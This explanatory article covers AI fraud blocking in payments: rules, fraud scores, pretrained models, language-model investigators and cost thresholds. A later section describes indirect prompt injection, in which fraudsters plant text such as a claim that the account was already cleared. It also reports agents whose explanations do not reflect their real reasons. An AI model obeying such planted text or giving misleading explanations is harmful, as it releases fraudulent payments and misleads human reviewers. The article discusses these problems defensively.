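# Automatic fraud blocking by AI: how payments are scored, stopped and reviewed

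## What a fraud-blocking system decides

Automatic fraud blocking uses software to refuse suspicious payments, or restrict the accounts behind them, before anyone has looked at the case. Banks, card networks, payment processors and online shops all run such systems. The systems combine rules that people have written or approved, such as a spending cap for new customers, with fraud scores, which are model outputs that rank or estimate how likely a payment is to be fraudulent. Most payments go through without the customer noticing anything. The rest trigger a warning, an extra check, a delay or a refusal.

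There are so many payments that checking them practically requires software. People made about 111 billion payments in 2024 with cards from the EU and the wider European Economic Area, according to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank. That is roughly 3,500 payments a second. About 17 million of the year's payments were fraudulent.

### A card payment

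When a customer buys headphones from an online shop by card, three organisations take part besides the customer and the shop. The acquirer is a bank or payment firm that processes cards for the shop. The issuer is the bank that gave the customer the card. The card network sets the rules and carries messages between the acquirer and the issuer. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Market review of card scheme and processing fees* (2025) describes this arrangement for Mastercard and Visa.

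The shop has the first chance to stop the payment. It can refuse the order before requesting payment, perhaps because someone has just tried six other cards on the same device. The acquirer, or a payment processor working between it and the shop, can do the same a moment later. If both let the order through, an authorisation request goes over the network to the issuer, which approves or declines it within seconds, according to a Visa announcement in FF News. The issuer knows the customer's balance and spending history, which the shop can't see, but unlike the shop it usually doesn't know what the customer is buying.

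Fraud checks have to fit inside those seconds. Wickramanayake, Kapugama Geeganage and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods*, point out that a real-time detector adds its own running time to every payment. Under Mastercard's *Transaction Processing Rules*, if an issuer exceeds the maximum response time, the network's stand-in service or another provider named by the issuer decides instead. The issuer is still liable for anything the stand-in service approves. Visa's equivalent takes milliseconds and follows limits the issuer chose beforehand, according to Nilson Report's *Visa Adds Artificial Intelligence to Stand-In Processing*. If Mastercard detects fraud across a range of one bank's card numbers, it may also decline some or all of the requests for that range that reach its stand-in service, a measure so broad that it is bound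 to affect honest cardholders too.

Approval only reserves the money. Afterwards, the banks exchange the final details, which is called clearing, and move the money between them, which is called settlement. Visa's *Authorization Framework Will Be Updated to Simplify Authorization Processing Time Frames*, a notice about rules that took effect in April 2024, allows up to ten calendar days between authorisation and clearing when a customer buys remotely. So a shop that sells headphones can review an approved order again, and cancel it, any time before the parcel leaves, but a shop that sells game codes can't because it delivers them almost immediately.

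If the fraud is discovered later, the cardholder can dispute the payment. For Visa cards, the time limit is typically 120 days, according to Chargeblast, a vendor in the disputes business. A successful dispute ends in a chargeback, which takes the money back from the shop's side. Chargebacks also bring a fee and extra work, as Wickramanayake and colleagues note, so shops have their own reason to block payments.

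### A bank transfer

Fewer companies can stop a transfer than a card payment. The customer enters a payee and an amount in the bank's app and confirms. No shop, acquirer or card network is involved, so the paying bank does most of the work of preventing fraud. It can compare the payee's name with the name on the receiving account, show a warning, ask for another proof of identity, or delay or refuse the payment. It can take as long as the law and the customer's patience allow before it sends the money. The EU's Instant Payments Regulation then requires an instant transfer to arrive within ten seconds. The receiving bank can reject the money or freeze the receiving account, but a prepared fraudster can move the money on within minutes.

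For the same reason, recovering the money depends on speed. British banks share a platform on which the victim's bank can alert the bank that received the money. UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, credits the platform with greatly improving the chances of a freeze in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026). Transfers have no general equivalent of the card chargeback, so customers bear more of the losses. The EBA and ECB found that in 2024, customers in the EU and EEA bore about 85% of fraud losses on transfers and 38% on cards.

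Britain has moved some of that cost onto banks. Since October 2024, they have had to reimburse many scam victims up to £85,000, according to LBC's *Jump in APP scam losses* (2026). A refund from the victim's own bank covers the loss, but the criminal still has the money.

### Strangers and deceived customers

These systems deal with two types of fraud. In unauthorised fraud, a stranger makes the payment, for instance with stolen card details or a stolen banking password. In an authorised payment scam, a criminal tricks the real customer into making the payment. The British payments industry calls this authorised push payment (APP) fraud.

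UK Finance counted £1.28 billion of fraud losses in 2025, before any recoveries: £703.4 million from unauthorised fraud and £576.4 million from scams. Scams made up 35% of the total in 2020 and 45% in 2025. In the first half of 2026, they accounted for £316 million of the £659.5 million lost, or 48%, according to figures reported by LBC. In the EU and EEA, fraud across the main payment methods reached €4.2 billion in 2024, about 0.002% of the value of all payments. The total was up 17% in a year and included €2.5 billion in transfers and €1.3 billion on cards. Fraudsters placed the order themselves in around 90% of card fraud by value. Most transfer fraud involved deceiving payers into placing the order, and this share rose from 65% to 74% by value in a single year.

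A stranger using a customer's card or account tends to leave traces in payment data, such as a new device, an odd location or unusual purchases, but a scam victim pays from the usual phone with the usual password. Extra proof of identity does not help much, because the right person supplies it. The EBA warned in December 2025 that fraudsters now manipulate legitimate users into authenticating the payment. Banks also miss the earlier contact that would reveal the scam. According to UK Finance's *Half Year Fraud Report 2025* (2025), the criminal has often been in long contact with the victim on social media or other platforms that banks cannot see before a bank has any chance of spotting the fraud.

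A name check can expose a criminal who poses as the customer's solicitor and sends new account details, because the name on the account may not match. It is less help against an investment scam, where the payee is exactly who the customer meant to pay. Investment scams often start with small payments that look ordinary, so that larger ones later seem to continue a habit, and customers who believe in the investment tend to click through warnings. Romance scams also involve repeated payments, with an average of 9.7 per case in 2025. Victims may take years to realise what happened, so some of the losses in the 2025 figures began well before that year.

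Unauthorised payment fraud and scams overlap more than they appear to in the statistics. Criminals often trick a cardholder into reading out a one-time passcode and then use it themselves. The payment counts as unauthorised, even though it relies on the same kind of deception as a scam.

### From approval to a frozen account

What happens to a payment depends on both its fraud score and the thresholds somebody has chosen, which are the scores at which the system switches from one action to another. The possible actions go beyond approving or blocking the payment.

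| Action | What happens | What it can cost a legitimate customer |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The payment goes through | Nothing |
| Warn | The customer sees a message about possible fraud and may continue | A few seconds |
| Step-up check | The customer must first give an extra proof of identity or intent | A minute, or the purchase if the phone is out of reach |
| Hold | One payment waits while the firm checks it | Hours or days, perhaps a missed deadline |
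| Send to review | A person examines the case and picks another action | The wait for a reviewer |
| Refuse | The payment fails | The purchase, unless another card works |
| Freeze | The owner cannot use the money in the account | Access to wages, rent money and savings |

The order is only approximate, since a two-day hold on a house deposit can make the sale fall through, while a refused card at a supermarket till is a nuisance to someone who carries a second one. Review overlaps with holding because a payment usually has to wait if a person is going to check it first. Refusals and freezes count as automatic blocks when they take effect before anyone has reviewed the case. Not every firm can take all of these actions; a shop can refuse an order but cannot freeze a bank account.

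### Three meanings of "human in the loop"

Firms often say that a human is "in the loop". The phrase can mean at least three things, which protect customers to very different degrees.

Human review can mean that the software only flags a payment, and nothing happens to the customer until a member of staff agrees. *Designing fraud-prevention systems that keep analysts in the loop* (2026), a technical article, limits this to ambiguous cases. The system automatically approves low-risk payments and acts on clear high-risk ones, while analysts review payments with scores in between, a range known as the review band.

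Human review can also come after the action, when a block takes effect at once and a person looks at it later because the customer complained or the case came up in a sample. The same article recommends that analysts examine samples of both automatic approvals and automatic blocks, to find missed fraud as well as wrongly blocked payments. This may improve the system a good deal, but it doesn't help a traveller whose card failed at a hotel desk the night before.

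"Human in the loop" can also mean that staff supervise the system as a whole. They watch error rates, change rules and move thresholds, and may never see an individual payment. A bank could truthfully claim a human in the loop on this basis even if software alone made every decision to block a payment. When a firm uses the phrase, a useful question is whether the person acts before the customer is affected.

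### Counting the errors

A false positive is a legitimate payment or customer that the system flags as fraudulent. It is also a false decline if it ends in a refused payment, but not if it leads only to a step-up check that the customer passes. Missed fraud is a fraudulent payment that the system lets through. Recall and precision describe the balance between these errors. Recall is the share of fraudulent payments that the system flags, and precision is the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent.

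Suppose that 1,000 out of 1,000,000 payments are fraudulent. The system catches 800 of them and misses 200, so its recall is 80%. It also wrongly flags 0.5% of the 999,000 legitimate payments, which is 4,995. Of the 5,795 flagged payments, 800 are fraudulent, so its precision is about 14%. It flags roughly six legitimate payments for every fraudulent one.

Overall accuracy hides this completely. The system is right about 99.5% of payments, and a system that approved everything would be right about 99.9%.

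The cause is the base rate, meaning how rare fraud is to begin with. If *p* is the share of payments that are fraudulent, *r* the recall and *f* the share of legitimate payments wrongly flagged, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,f}$$

With *r* fixed at 80% and *f* at 0.5%, precision depends only on *p*. The highest and lowest values of *p* below are the extremes among the real datasets that Wickramanayake and colleagues surveyed, and the European rates come from the EBA and ECB.

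| Share of payments that are fraudulent | Fraud caught per million payments | Legitimate payments flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004% (one bank's dataset) | 32 | 5,000 | 0.6% |
| 0.015% (all EU/EEA card payments, 2024) | 120 | 4,999 | 2.3% |
| 0.068% (remote EU/EEA card payments, 2024) | 544 | 4,997 | 9.8% |
| 0.1% (the example above) | 800 | 4,995 | 13.8% |
| 1.84% (one payment gateway's dataset) | 14,720 | 4,908 | 75.0% |

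The European rows somewhat understate precision, because their fraud rates count only fraud that went through. Fraud is more common among attempted payments, which are what a detector has to sort. Still, a precision figure means little without the base rate, because a vendor who tests on a fraud-heavy dataset will report higher precision than the system would achieve on real payments.

Low precision is not always a reason to flag fewer payments, because the two kinds of error have different consequences. Wickramanayake and colleagues stress that a false positive leads to an investigation and loses some of the customer's goodwill, while missed fraud can use up everything available on the card. The average British case of remote card fraud in 2025 cost £132, so catching 800 cases would save roughly £106,000, or £21 for each of the 4,995 legitimate payments flagged. If a false positive costs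 the firm and its customer more than that, this detector does more harm than good, unless the thief would have gone on to spend more. The average investment scam cost nearly £15,000. If the detector were as accurate on scams, which is optimistic, it would break even at about £2,400 per false positive, enough to pay for a long telephone call with every customer flagged.

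## Rules, model scores and language models

Most large payment firms check every payment with a set of rules and a model that produces a fraud score. Some have begun to add a language model for the cases that remain unclear. *SR-Fraud* (2026) proposes a language-model agent for judging payments. The design assumes that rules and a standard model screen every payment and pass only risky or ambiguous cases to the agent.

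The main reason is time. Ant International, which processes card payments for online merchants under the brand Antom, allows 250 milliseconds for the whole decision, and its scoring model takes about 47 milliseconds on average (Han, Jiang and colleagues, *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer*, 2026). *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (2026) tested language models on alerts about people who might be on a sanctions list, and a typical call took between 1.4 and 9.4 seconds.

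### Rules

A rule takes a few facts about a payment and triggers a fixed action. Here are three simple ones:

| Rule | What the system has to look up | How a fraudster gets round it |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse if the card or the receiving account is on the block list | One list | Uses a card or account that nobody has reported yet |
| Refuse if the card has already made five payments in the last half hour | A running count | Switches to another card |
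| Ask for a step-up check if the amount is over $1,000 | The amount | Splits the payment, or stays at $990 |

Similar examples appear in Fariha, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced fraud detection using machine learning models*.

Rules take almost no time to run because they use only lookups, counts and comparisons. They are also easy to explain, because the rule that fired is the whole cause of the refusal and staff can read it out to the customer. A firm can write a new rule and switch it on the same afternoon, with no training data. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *SAT-BO* that for these reasons rules remain the main method in the live systems of the payments company where they ran their tests.

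The same company usually adds a rule only after a fraud shows the need for it. Meanwhile, fraudsters test its existing rules. Han and colleagues traced one who changed cards after a refusal but kept the same device and internet address. After a second refusal, the fraudster changed both card and device. The third attempt, still from the same address, went through 120 seconds after the first. The fraudster tried each card only once, so a limit on the number of payments per card would not have been reached.

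A limit per internet address would have counted all three, but it would also catch office workers ordering lunch over a shared connection. *SHERLOCK* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on fraud investigation at the Chinese online retailer JD.com, gives the example of 20 delivery orders to one restaurant from a single internet address. This looks like a coordinated attack, but the company's experts regard it as normal where a campus or an office building shares one connection.

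Rules can also contradict one another. Suppose one rule approves any payment to a payee the customer has paid before, and another refuses any payment over $5,000 from a new device. A tenant who uses a new phone to send $6,000 to a landlord they have paid before meets both conditions, and the outcome depends on which rule the software runs first. Different teams may have written the two rules years apart.

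Gaps in the rules are harder to spot than contradictions, because nothing happens when a payment falls into one. SAT-BO is a method of searching for these gaps. Luo and colleagues distinguish the written rules from the business principle behind them, using the example of a transfer service with three classes of user. The principle is that vip1 users may send up to $10,000 at a time, vip2 users up to $5,000 and vip3 users up to $1,000. The experts who wrote the rules covered vip1 and vip2 but forgot vip3, so no rule would stop a vip3 user from sending $10,000.

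The search starts by turning each rule into true-or-false statements, such as "the user is vip3" or "the amount is at most $10,000". A SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, then finds combinations that no rule rejects. Each combination shows how to create test payments, for example by taking real past transfers of up to $10,000 and changing the user to vip3.

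There may be far too many such recipes to try them all, so the method prioritises those that fit the most real traffic. In the paper's example of four past transfers, three were for $10,000 or less and one was for $5,000 or less, so the two recipes have a coverage of 75% and 25%. Measuring coverage requires resource-intensive queries of the transaction log, so the method limits them with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose where the solver searches next. Finally, the method reverses the best recipe to obtain a new rule: if the amount is at most $10,000, the user must not be vip3.

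That rule closes the gap, but it also blocks the transfers of up to $1,000 that vip3 users are allowed to make. The solver works only from the written rules. It can find payments that no rule checks, but someone who knows the business principle still has to decide which of them are wrong.

In a 15-day live trial, the share of test payments that got past the rules was 38% higher with SAT-BO than with randomly chosen values. This is good evidence that SAT-BO finds gaps in the rules faster than random testing. The trial did not measure whether closing those gaps reduced losses.

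### Fraud scores

A scoring model uses many more facts than a rule and combines them into one number. Some of these facts, called features, describe the customer's history, such as the usual amount, the usual hours and the time since the last payment. Others describe the device, such as how many different cards have been used on it this week, or the payee, such as how many different people have recently sent it money. Links between accounts, such as a shared device or a chain of transfers, can expose a group of fraudsters whose individual payments all look ordinary.

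In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, Sharma (2026) tested whether link features improve fraud detection on PaySim, a public set of 6.4 million simulated mobile-money transactions. Sharma added 40 artificial fraud rings, each with five accounts passing money among themselves. A model without link features caught 30 of the 39 ring transfers in the test data, and a model with them caught all 39. The training data included other transfers from the same rings, which made the task easier than catching a new ring would be. But on the ordinary fraud in PaySim, the link features reduced recall from 89.2% to 88.4%.

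At Ant International, Han and colleagues measured how much fraud their model found among the 0.5% of payments with the highest scores. With all its inputs, it found 10.1%. Removing the payment histories lowered this the most, to 1.8%. Without the links it found 5.5%, and without the ordinary features of the payment, 4.4%.

The model learns how to weigh these facts from past payments whose outcome is known. A common type of model, gradient-boosted trees, consists of several hundred small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors left by the ones before it. The outcomes, or labels, come mostly from chargebacks and customer reports. They can take months to arrive, a problem known as label delay, and a blocked payment produces no label. *TRIDENT-Seq* (2026) points out that each new business normally has to build up its own labels before it can train a detector. AlipayHK, one of the businesses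 in Ant International's tests, had only 732 examples of fraud.

A model will also use any accidental pattern in the data that separates fraud from legitimate payments. Sharma's first version looked almost perfect, with an average precision (a summary of precision over all possible thresholds) of 0.998 out of 1. But the simulator had made the sender's balances add up for 99% of the fraudulent transactions and only 21% of the legitimate ones. Without the balance fields, average precision fell to 0.77. Real data can have the same problem, for example if it includes a field that staff fill in only after confirming a fraud.

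#### What a score of 0.2 means

Only 0.129% of the PaySim transactions are fraudulent. To keep the model from simply approving everything, Sharma's training procedure counted each fraud about 774 times, which gave fraudulent and legitimate transactions equal weight overall. This is common practice and helps a model find rare cases, but it inflates the scores. If the training counts each fraud *w* times, and the model is otherwise perfect, a payment with a true fraud probability of *p* receives the score

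$$s = \frac{w\,p}{w\,p + (1-p)} \qquad\text{so that}\qquad p = \frac{s}{s + w\,(1-s)}$$

With *w* at 774, a score of 0.2 means a fraud probability of about 0.03%, and even a score of 0.8 means only about 0.5%. Sharma's results fit this well. Of the 103,165 test transactions that scored between 0.2 and 0.8, 184 (0.18%) were fraudulent.

A score is calibrated if it can be read as a probability, so that about 20% of the payments scoring 0.2 are fraudulent. To check this, a firm sorts recent payments into groups by score and compares each group's average score with its actual fraud rate. If the two differ, the firm can correct the scores with a formula like the one above, or fit a curve to the observed rates. Either way, it needs a sample in which fraud is as rare as in real traffic.

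Calibration matters a great deal to a firm that weighs the expected loss from a payment against the cost of refusing it. On a $1,000 payment, a 20% chance of fraud is an expected loss of $200, while a 0.03% chance is an expected loss of about 30 cents. A firm that set its threshold on the wrong reading would refuse many honest customers. A firm that acts on the riskiest 0.5% of payments needs only scores that rank payments in the right order, so calibration doesn't matter to it.

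#### Drift

A model's ranking of payments by risk and its calibration both get worse over time as fraudsters change tactics, customers change habits and firms launch new products. Engineers call this drift. A change in the amount of fraud is enough to make the probabilities wrong. If fraud doubles, payments that the model scores at a 1% risk will have a risk of about 2%.

At JD.com, Lu and colleagues tracked how often experts accepted a language-model system's analyses, and retrained the system whenever the weekly average fell by 5%. They retrained it twice in 90 days, the first time after about a month. The acceptance rate recovered both times, and the first recovery took about a week.

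Training on a longer history is only a partial solution, because old records describe customers and products that no longer exist. Partly for this reason, researchers at the digital bank Revolut limited their training data to 25 months (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026, *PRAGMA*).

### Models pretrained on payment sequences

Since 2025, several payment firms have published models that learn in two stages, much as language models do. In the first stage, called pretraining, the model learns to fill in missing parts of long payment histories or predict what comes next, which requires no fraud labels. In the second, the firm uses the labels it has to adjust the model to a particular task, such as detecting fraud. A model that has already learned how people normally pay should need fewer examples of fraud.

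Revolut's model, PRAGMA, learned from 24 billion events in the histories of 26 million users, including payments, app activity and messages. It was trained to reconstruct details of these events that had been hidden. Visa has described two models. TREASURE (Yeh, Saini and colleagues, 2025) learned from about six billion card payments to predict both the next payment and the card network's response to the current one, such as a decline. *TransactionGPT* (2025) uses three linked neural networks, for the fields of a payment, the payment as a whole and the sequence of payments. According to *CADENCE* (2026), the Brazilian bank Nubank and the fraud-detection firm Featurespace also have pretrained models that predict payment sequences. Ostroukhov and colleagues note that Nubank's model adds conventional features in the second stage.

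In *SeqLLM*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an existing language model to read payment events as if they were words, then passed the numerical representations of those events to WeChat Pay's ordinary fraud detector.

| Operator | Compared with | Type of test | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant International (Han and colleagues) | Regularly refitted gradient-boosted trees | Random split of live payments | Chargeback rate 28% lower while the models made the decisions |
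| WeChat Pay (Li and colleagues) | The same detector without the pretrained inputs | Random split of live users | Recall among the riskiest 1% of payments up 33.1 percentage points |
| Revolut (Ostroukhov and colleagues) | A fraud model built for the single task | Past data | Precision up 16.7% and recall up 64.7%, in relative terms |
| Visa, TREASURE (Yeh and colleagues) | The system in use at Visa | Past data, final month November 2022 | 111% better on an undisclosed measure |

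The results all support the same conclusion, but some are stronger evidence than others. Revolut reports only relative gains, so its 64.7% could mean a rise in recall from 10% to 16% or from 50% to 82%. Visa does not say what its 111% measures, and TREASURE was not yet in full use when the paper appeared.

Ant International's trial is the most informative. From June to October 2026, it split 30% of the platform's payments at random between three models, and each could intervene on 0.5% of its share. For the first eight weeks, the models only scored payments. The 0.5% of payments each model rated riskiest contained 7.4% of the fraud for the gradient-boosted trees, 16.5% for an existing neural network and 29.8% for the new model. Once the models could intervene, the new model's chargeback rate was 28% lower than that of the trees. The paper's headline figure, a 37.88% lower loss rate, covers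 the whole trial, including the weeks when no model intervened, so 28% is the safer estimate.

Even that may change, because the count of losses closed 11 days after the last payment, long before the usual time limit for disputes, and many disputes had yet to arrive. The comparison between the three models is still fair, since all had the same cut-off.

The trial also suggests a small benefit to honest customers, because with a fixed number of interventions, a model that catches more fraud flags fewer legitimate payments. Even so, in separate tests on three of the group's businesses, average precision stayed below 1% even with all the labels, which means the great majority of flagged payments were legitimate.

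Pretraining accounts for only part of these gains. Ostroukhov and colleagues also trained their medium-sized model without pretraining, and the pretrained version had 8% higher precision and 17% higher recall. Compared with the older fraud model, the pretrained version had 12.3% higher precision and 66.4% higher recall. Together, these figures imply that the network without pretraining already had about 42% higher recall than the older model. Similarly, a version of Visa's TREASURE that learned only to spot abnormal payments was already 96% better than the existing system. Most of the improvement seems to come from giving a large network the full history, which earlier models received only in summary.

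Pretraining helps most where labels are scarce. For AlipayHK, a pretrained model given a tenth of the labels, or roughly 73 frauds, placed 27.8% of all fraud among the 0.5% of payments it scored as riskiest. The same network without pretraining placed 10.4% there, even when given all 732 labeled frauds.

### Language models that investigate cases

Scoring models take numbers and categories as input. A language model can also read a customer's complaint, a merchant's description of its business or an investigator's notes, and can write up what it found. It is called an agent if it can also call other programs, look at the results and choose what to check next.

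The *FAA Framework* (2025), a system for investigating card fraud, divides the work among several agents. One plans the investigation, another writes and runs code to extract data and draw charts, a third interprets the charts, and a fourth writes the report. When the planner judges that further investigation is unlikely to change the assessment, a separate agent decides whether the payments were legitimate. Investigations took seven steps on average in a test on 500 cases, according to Gabani's survey of the field, *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026).

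How the agent's conclusion is used matters most to the customer. Some systems only draft a conclusion and leave the decision to a person, while others close alerts or trigger action against an account.

#### Systems that draft

JD.com's SHERLOCK uses a language model to draft case analyses for human experts. The model lists the risks in a case, checks them against a collection of company knowledge and proposes a verdict, which an expert accepts or corrects. In a live trial, the company sent 80% of cases through SHERLOCK and the rest through an older system that filled in standard text. The average review time fell from 15.2 minutes to 3.1, and the share of analyses that experts accepted rose from 31% to 82%. Neither figure shows that the final decisions improved, since experts can also save time by checking less.

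A separate test on 1,000 cases suggests why JD.com kept its experts. SHERLOCK found 84% of the malicious cases, compared with 82% for the company's existing combination of rules and conventional models. But it also wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless cases, compared with 4% for the existing system. Of the cases SHERLOCK flagged, 89% were malicious, compared with 95% for the existing system.

*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a similar division of labour for detecting money mules, people whose accounts are used to move stolen money. A detection model raises the alerts, a language model writes an explanation of each one, and three analysts decide. The analysts said the explanations made alerts easier to sort, though the system had been live for only a month.

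#### Systems that decide

At WeChat Pay, a small language model scans about 50 million merchants a day, and a larger one ranks the most suspicious for action. Li and colleagues give the example of a shop that was registered as a clothing seller but sold jade by livestream. Its wording was odd but proved nothing, and its payments looked ordinary individually. Together they showed night-time sales to elderly buyers across many provinces.

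For three months before launch, the company ran the new model alongside the old one without letting it affect any merchant. Within 30 days, 97.5% of the merchants the new model flagged proved risky, compared with 92.0% for the old model, which read only text. After launch, about 2% of the merchants who faced action appealed, compared with 12% under the old model, and none of the appeals succeeded.

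This is the strongest published result for a language model used close to the point of enforcement. However, "proved risky" often meant that the company's other risk systems had flagged the same merchant, so the 97.5% partly measures agreement between systems. The paper mentions both review and enforcement but does not explain when staff step in, so it is not clear evidence about automatic blocks.

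The smaller tests are less encouraging. Sharma gave an agent 60 difficult cases from the simulated data, half of them fraudulent. The agent could look up the transaction, the fraud score and its main causes, the linked accounts and similar past cases. It got 39 right, or 65.0%. A simple rule that called a case fraudulent if its score was 0.5 or more got 43 right, or 71.7%. The four-case gap could be due to chance, and the agent ran on Llama 3.3, a 2024 model that is far behind the best ones of late 2026. Even so, any firm should compare an agent with the bare score before giving it authority.

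Language models assess alerts much better when they have access to the right records. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) compared ways of deciding which money-laundering alerts to escalate, using F1, which combines precision and recall in one number between 0 and 1. A traditional set of rules scored 0.29, with a recall of 78% but a precision of only 18%. A language model given only the alert scored 0.41, less than conventional machine learning. It scored 0.59 when relevant records were retrieved for it, and 0.62 with further checks.

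None of the 18 studies of fraud and investigation in Gabani's survey, which covers work up to May 2026, reported the time per decision, the cost per decision or whether the model's confidence was calibrated.

### How language models go wrong

#### Errors of fact

The language models JD.com tested often misinterpreted cases before the company adapted them. Between 63% and 78% of the risk factors they listed matched the facts, and they wrongly flagged at least 58% of harmless cases. One model classed "Treasure Island" purchases as speculation in rare collectibles, but Treasure Island is JD.com's auction service for cheap second-hand and surplus goods. With adaptation and access to company knowledge, the share of accurate risk factors rose to 92%. The unadapted models included DeepSeek-R1, from early 2025. Newer models would probably do better, but any general model would still need to be given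 a company's private vocabulary.

Small error rates still matter when a model closes cases by itself. In the sanctions test, three language models compared the date of birth in an alert with the one on the list, and got it right 98.3% to 98.5% of the time. At that rate, a model would make 150 to 170 mistakes in 10,000 alerts, on a comparison that a few lines of code would get right every time. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* concludes that this is too inaccurate for the step that determines whether a listed person gets through. Code should handle checks that have an exact answer, and the language model can then quote the result.

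#### Instructions hidden in the case file

Fraudsters write some of the text that an agent reads, including the payment reference, the shop's description and the wording of a dispute. Any of these can contain an instruction to the model, for example to treat the account as already cleared by an earlier reviewer. This is called indirect prompt injection. Gabani cites a public competition in which all 13 leading models were vulnerable, with 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts succeeding.

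An attack on the most resistant model succeeds half a percent of the time, but payment fraudsters can easily try again. If each attempt were independent, 100 attempts would give a 39% chance of at least one success. In a related attack, attackers plant misleading material among the past cases or documents that the agent consults. Gabani found no published test that combined several such attacks on a complete fraud-review process. A firm can limit the damage by keeping outsiders' text separate from its own records and by not letting the agent release money.

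#### Explanations that are not the reason

A language model writes its explanation as plausible text, like everything else it writes, so the stated reasons are not guaranteed to be the ones that produced the verdict. Gabani describes studies in which models' explanations of their decisions differed sharply from measurements of which inputs had mattered. In others, researchers edited the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, and the final answer did not always change to match.

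In one case, Sharma's agent investigated a withdrawal of 411,566.70 involving an account that had started empty and received money from nine senders. The fraud score was 0.677. In its report, the agent described this score as the strongest evidence, but it cleared the transaction because it resembled a legitimate past case more closely than a fraudulent one. The transaction was fraudulent. The agent disagreed with the score in eight cases. Each time, it cleared a transaction that the score had marked as fraud and gave the same argument about similar cases. Every report was coherent, but the agent was wrong in six of the eight cases.

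Explanations of conventional scores have a firmer basis. For tree models, TreeSHAP calculates how much each feature raised or lowered a particular score. The result describes the model accurately, though it doesn't show that the model was right. For a rule, the explanation is exact because the condition that fired is the reason.

### When a rule and a model disagree

At Ant International, a program combines the fraud score with the active rules as the last step before a decision. Any such program needs an order of precedence. None of the trials above compared different orders, so the order has to be chosen based on each rule's purpose.

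Some rules apply regardless of how likely fraud is. A payment should stop, however low its score, if the customer has reported the card stolen, the law forbids payments to the recipient, or the payment would exceed a spending limit the customer has set.

Other rules are rough guesses about fraud, such as refusing every payment over $1,000. When such a rule disagrees with a well-tested model score, the firm should normally follow the score. The model already takes the amount into account, along with other evidence, such as a customer's habit of buying a laptop from the same shop every three years. The firm can keep the rule's condition as one of the model's features but stop using the rule to refuse payments. Before doing so, it can run the rule for a few weeks without blocking payments and see which frauds it would have caught that the model missed.

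The exception is a new attack, because the model has no examples of it and the labels may take months. An emergency rule should temporarily override a low score in that case. JD.com does something similar. Its staff add a new tactic to the language model's reference material at once, then include it in the next retraining. An emergency rule needs an expiry date so that it doesn't stay in force after it is outdated and forgotten.

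Rules that approve payments deserve more suspicion than rules that refuse them, because fraudsters build up routine-looking activity on accounts before misusing them, as Han and colleagues describe. A rule that approves anything sent to a familiar payee or from an old account should not cancel a high score. At most, it might turn a refusal into a step-up check.

The safest arrangement is to let a language model flag a payment with a low score, but not clear one with a high score unless a person agrees. An attacker would use a hidden instruction to get payments cleared, and Sharma's agent also made its extra mistakes by clearing payments.

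Sending disagreements between the agent and the score to a person has limited value. Sharma tried a rule that did this when the score was fairly decisive. It picked out two of the 60 cases, and the agent was wrong in both, but Sharma had designed the rule after seeing the same cases. The agent made 21 errors in total, and no rule based on disagreement could have found the 15 where the score was also wrong. A firm therefore also has to check cases where its systems agreed, and *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* recommends sampling from the alerts that the model has closed.

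## From a score to an action

A payment with a calibrated fraud score of 0.5 is as likely to be legitimate as fraudulent. Whether to refuse it depends on what each kind of mistake costs, and researchers make very different assumptions about those costs. *SecureBank* (2025), a proposed security design for banks, treats a missed fraud as 50 times as costly as a false positive, and describes the figure as an experimental assumption. *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (Bourla, 2026) treats a false positive as 13 times as costly as a missed fraud, because a wrongful refusal can lose the firm a customer's future business.

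Suppose a false positive costs *C*<sub>FP</sub> and a missed fraud costs *C*<sub>FN</sub>. If the probability of fraud is *s*, flagging the payment has an expected cost of (1 − *s*)*C*<sub>FP</sub> and approving it has an expected cost of *sC*<sub>FN</sub>. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

$$s > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

This threshold is about 2% with SecureBank's weights and about 93% with Bourla's, so the payment that scored 0.5 is well over the first and well under the second.

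Bourla's results show how much the choice of threshold matters. The test data contained 118,108 online purchases, of which 4,064 were fraudulent. With a threshold meant to flag about 0.15% of legitimate purchases, the model flagged 1,331 purchases, 86% of them fraudulent. But at 13 points per false positive and one per missed fraud, the total was 5,393 points, worse than the 4,064 points for flagging nothing. With a threshold chosen to minimise the points, the same model, ranking the purchases in the same order, flagged only 241 purchases, 95% of them fraudulent, and the total fell to 3,977.

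Fixed weights also do not vary with the size of the payment. *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (Höppner, Baesens and colleagues, 2020) sets the cost of a missed fraud equal to the amount stolen, and the cost of any flag equal to the staff time needed to investigate and contact the customer. The threshold is then the staff cost divided by the amount. If the staff cost is €10, the threshold for a €1,000 transfer is 1%, so a transfer of that size with a 10% risk is worth flagging even though it is probably legitimate. For a €50 transfer, the threshold is 20%.

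This rule is reasonable for deciding when to phone a customer but poor for deciding when to refuse a payment, because it leaves out the customer's annoyance. Höppner and colleagues note that a firm could include it.

### Amazon's FraudFox

Amazon uses a system that takes into account the customer's annoyance and the profit on the sale. Butler, Fan and Faloutsos describe it in *FraudFox* (2026). FraudFox combines the scores of several risk models into one probability of fraud, then compares that probability with a limit that depends on the price of the order.

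#### Reweighting the scores

FraudFox gives each risk model a weight, adds up the weighted scores and converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. When Amazon learns whether an order was fraudulent, the system adjusts the weights:

$$\mathbf{w}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{w}_{\text{old}} + a\,\mathbf{K}\,(z-y)$$

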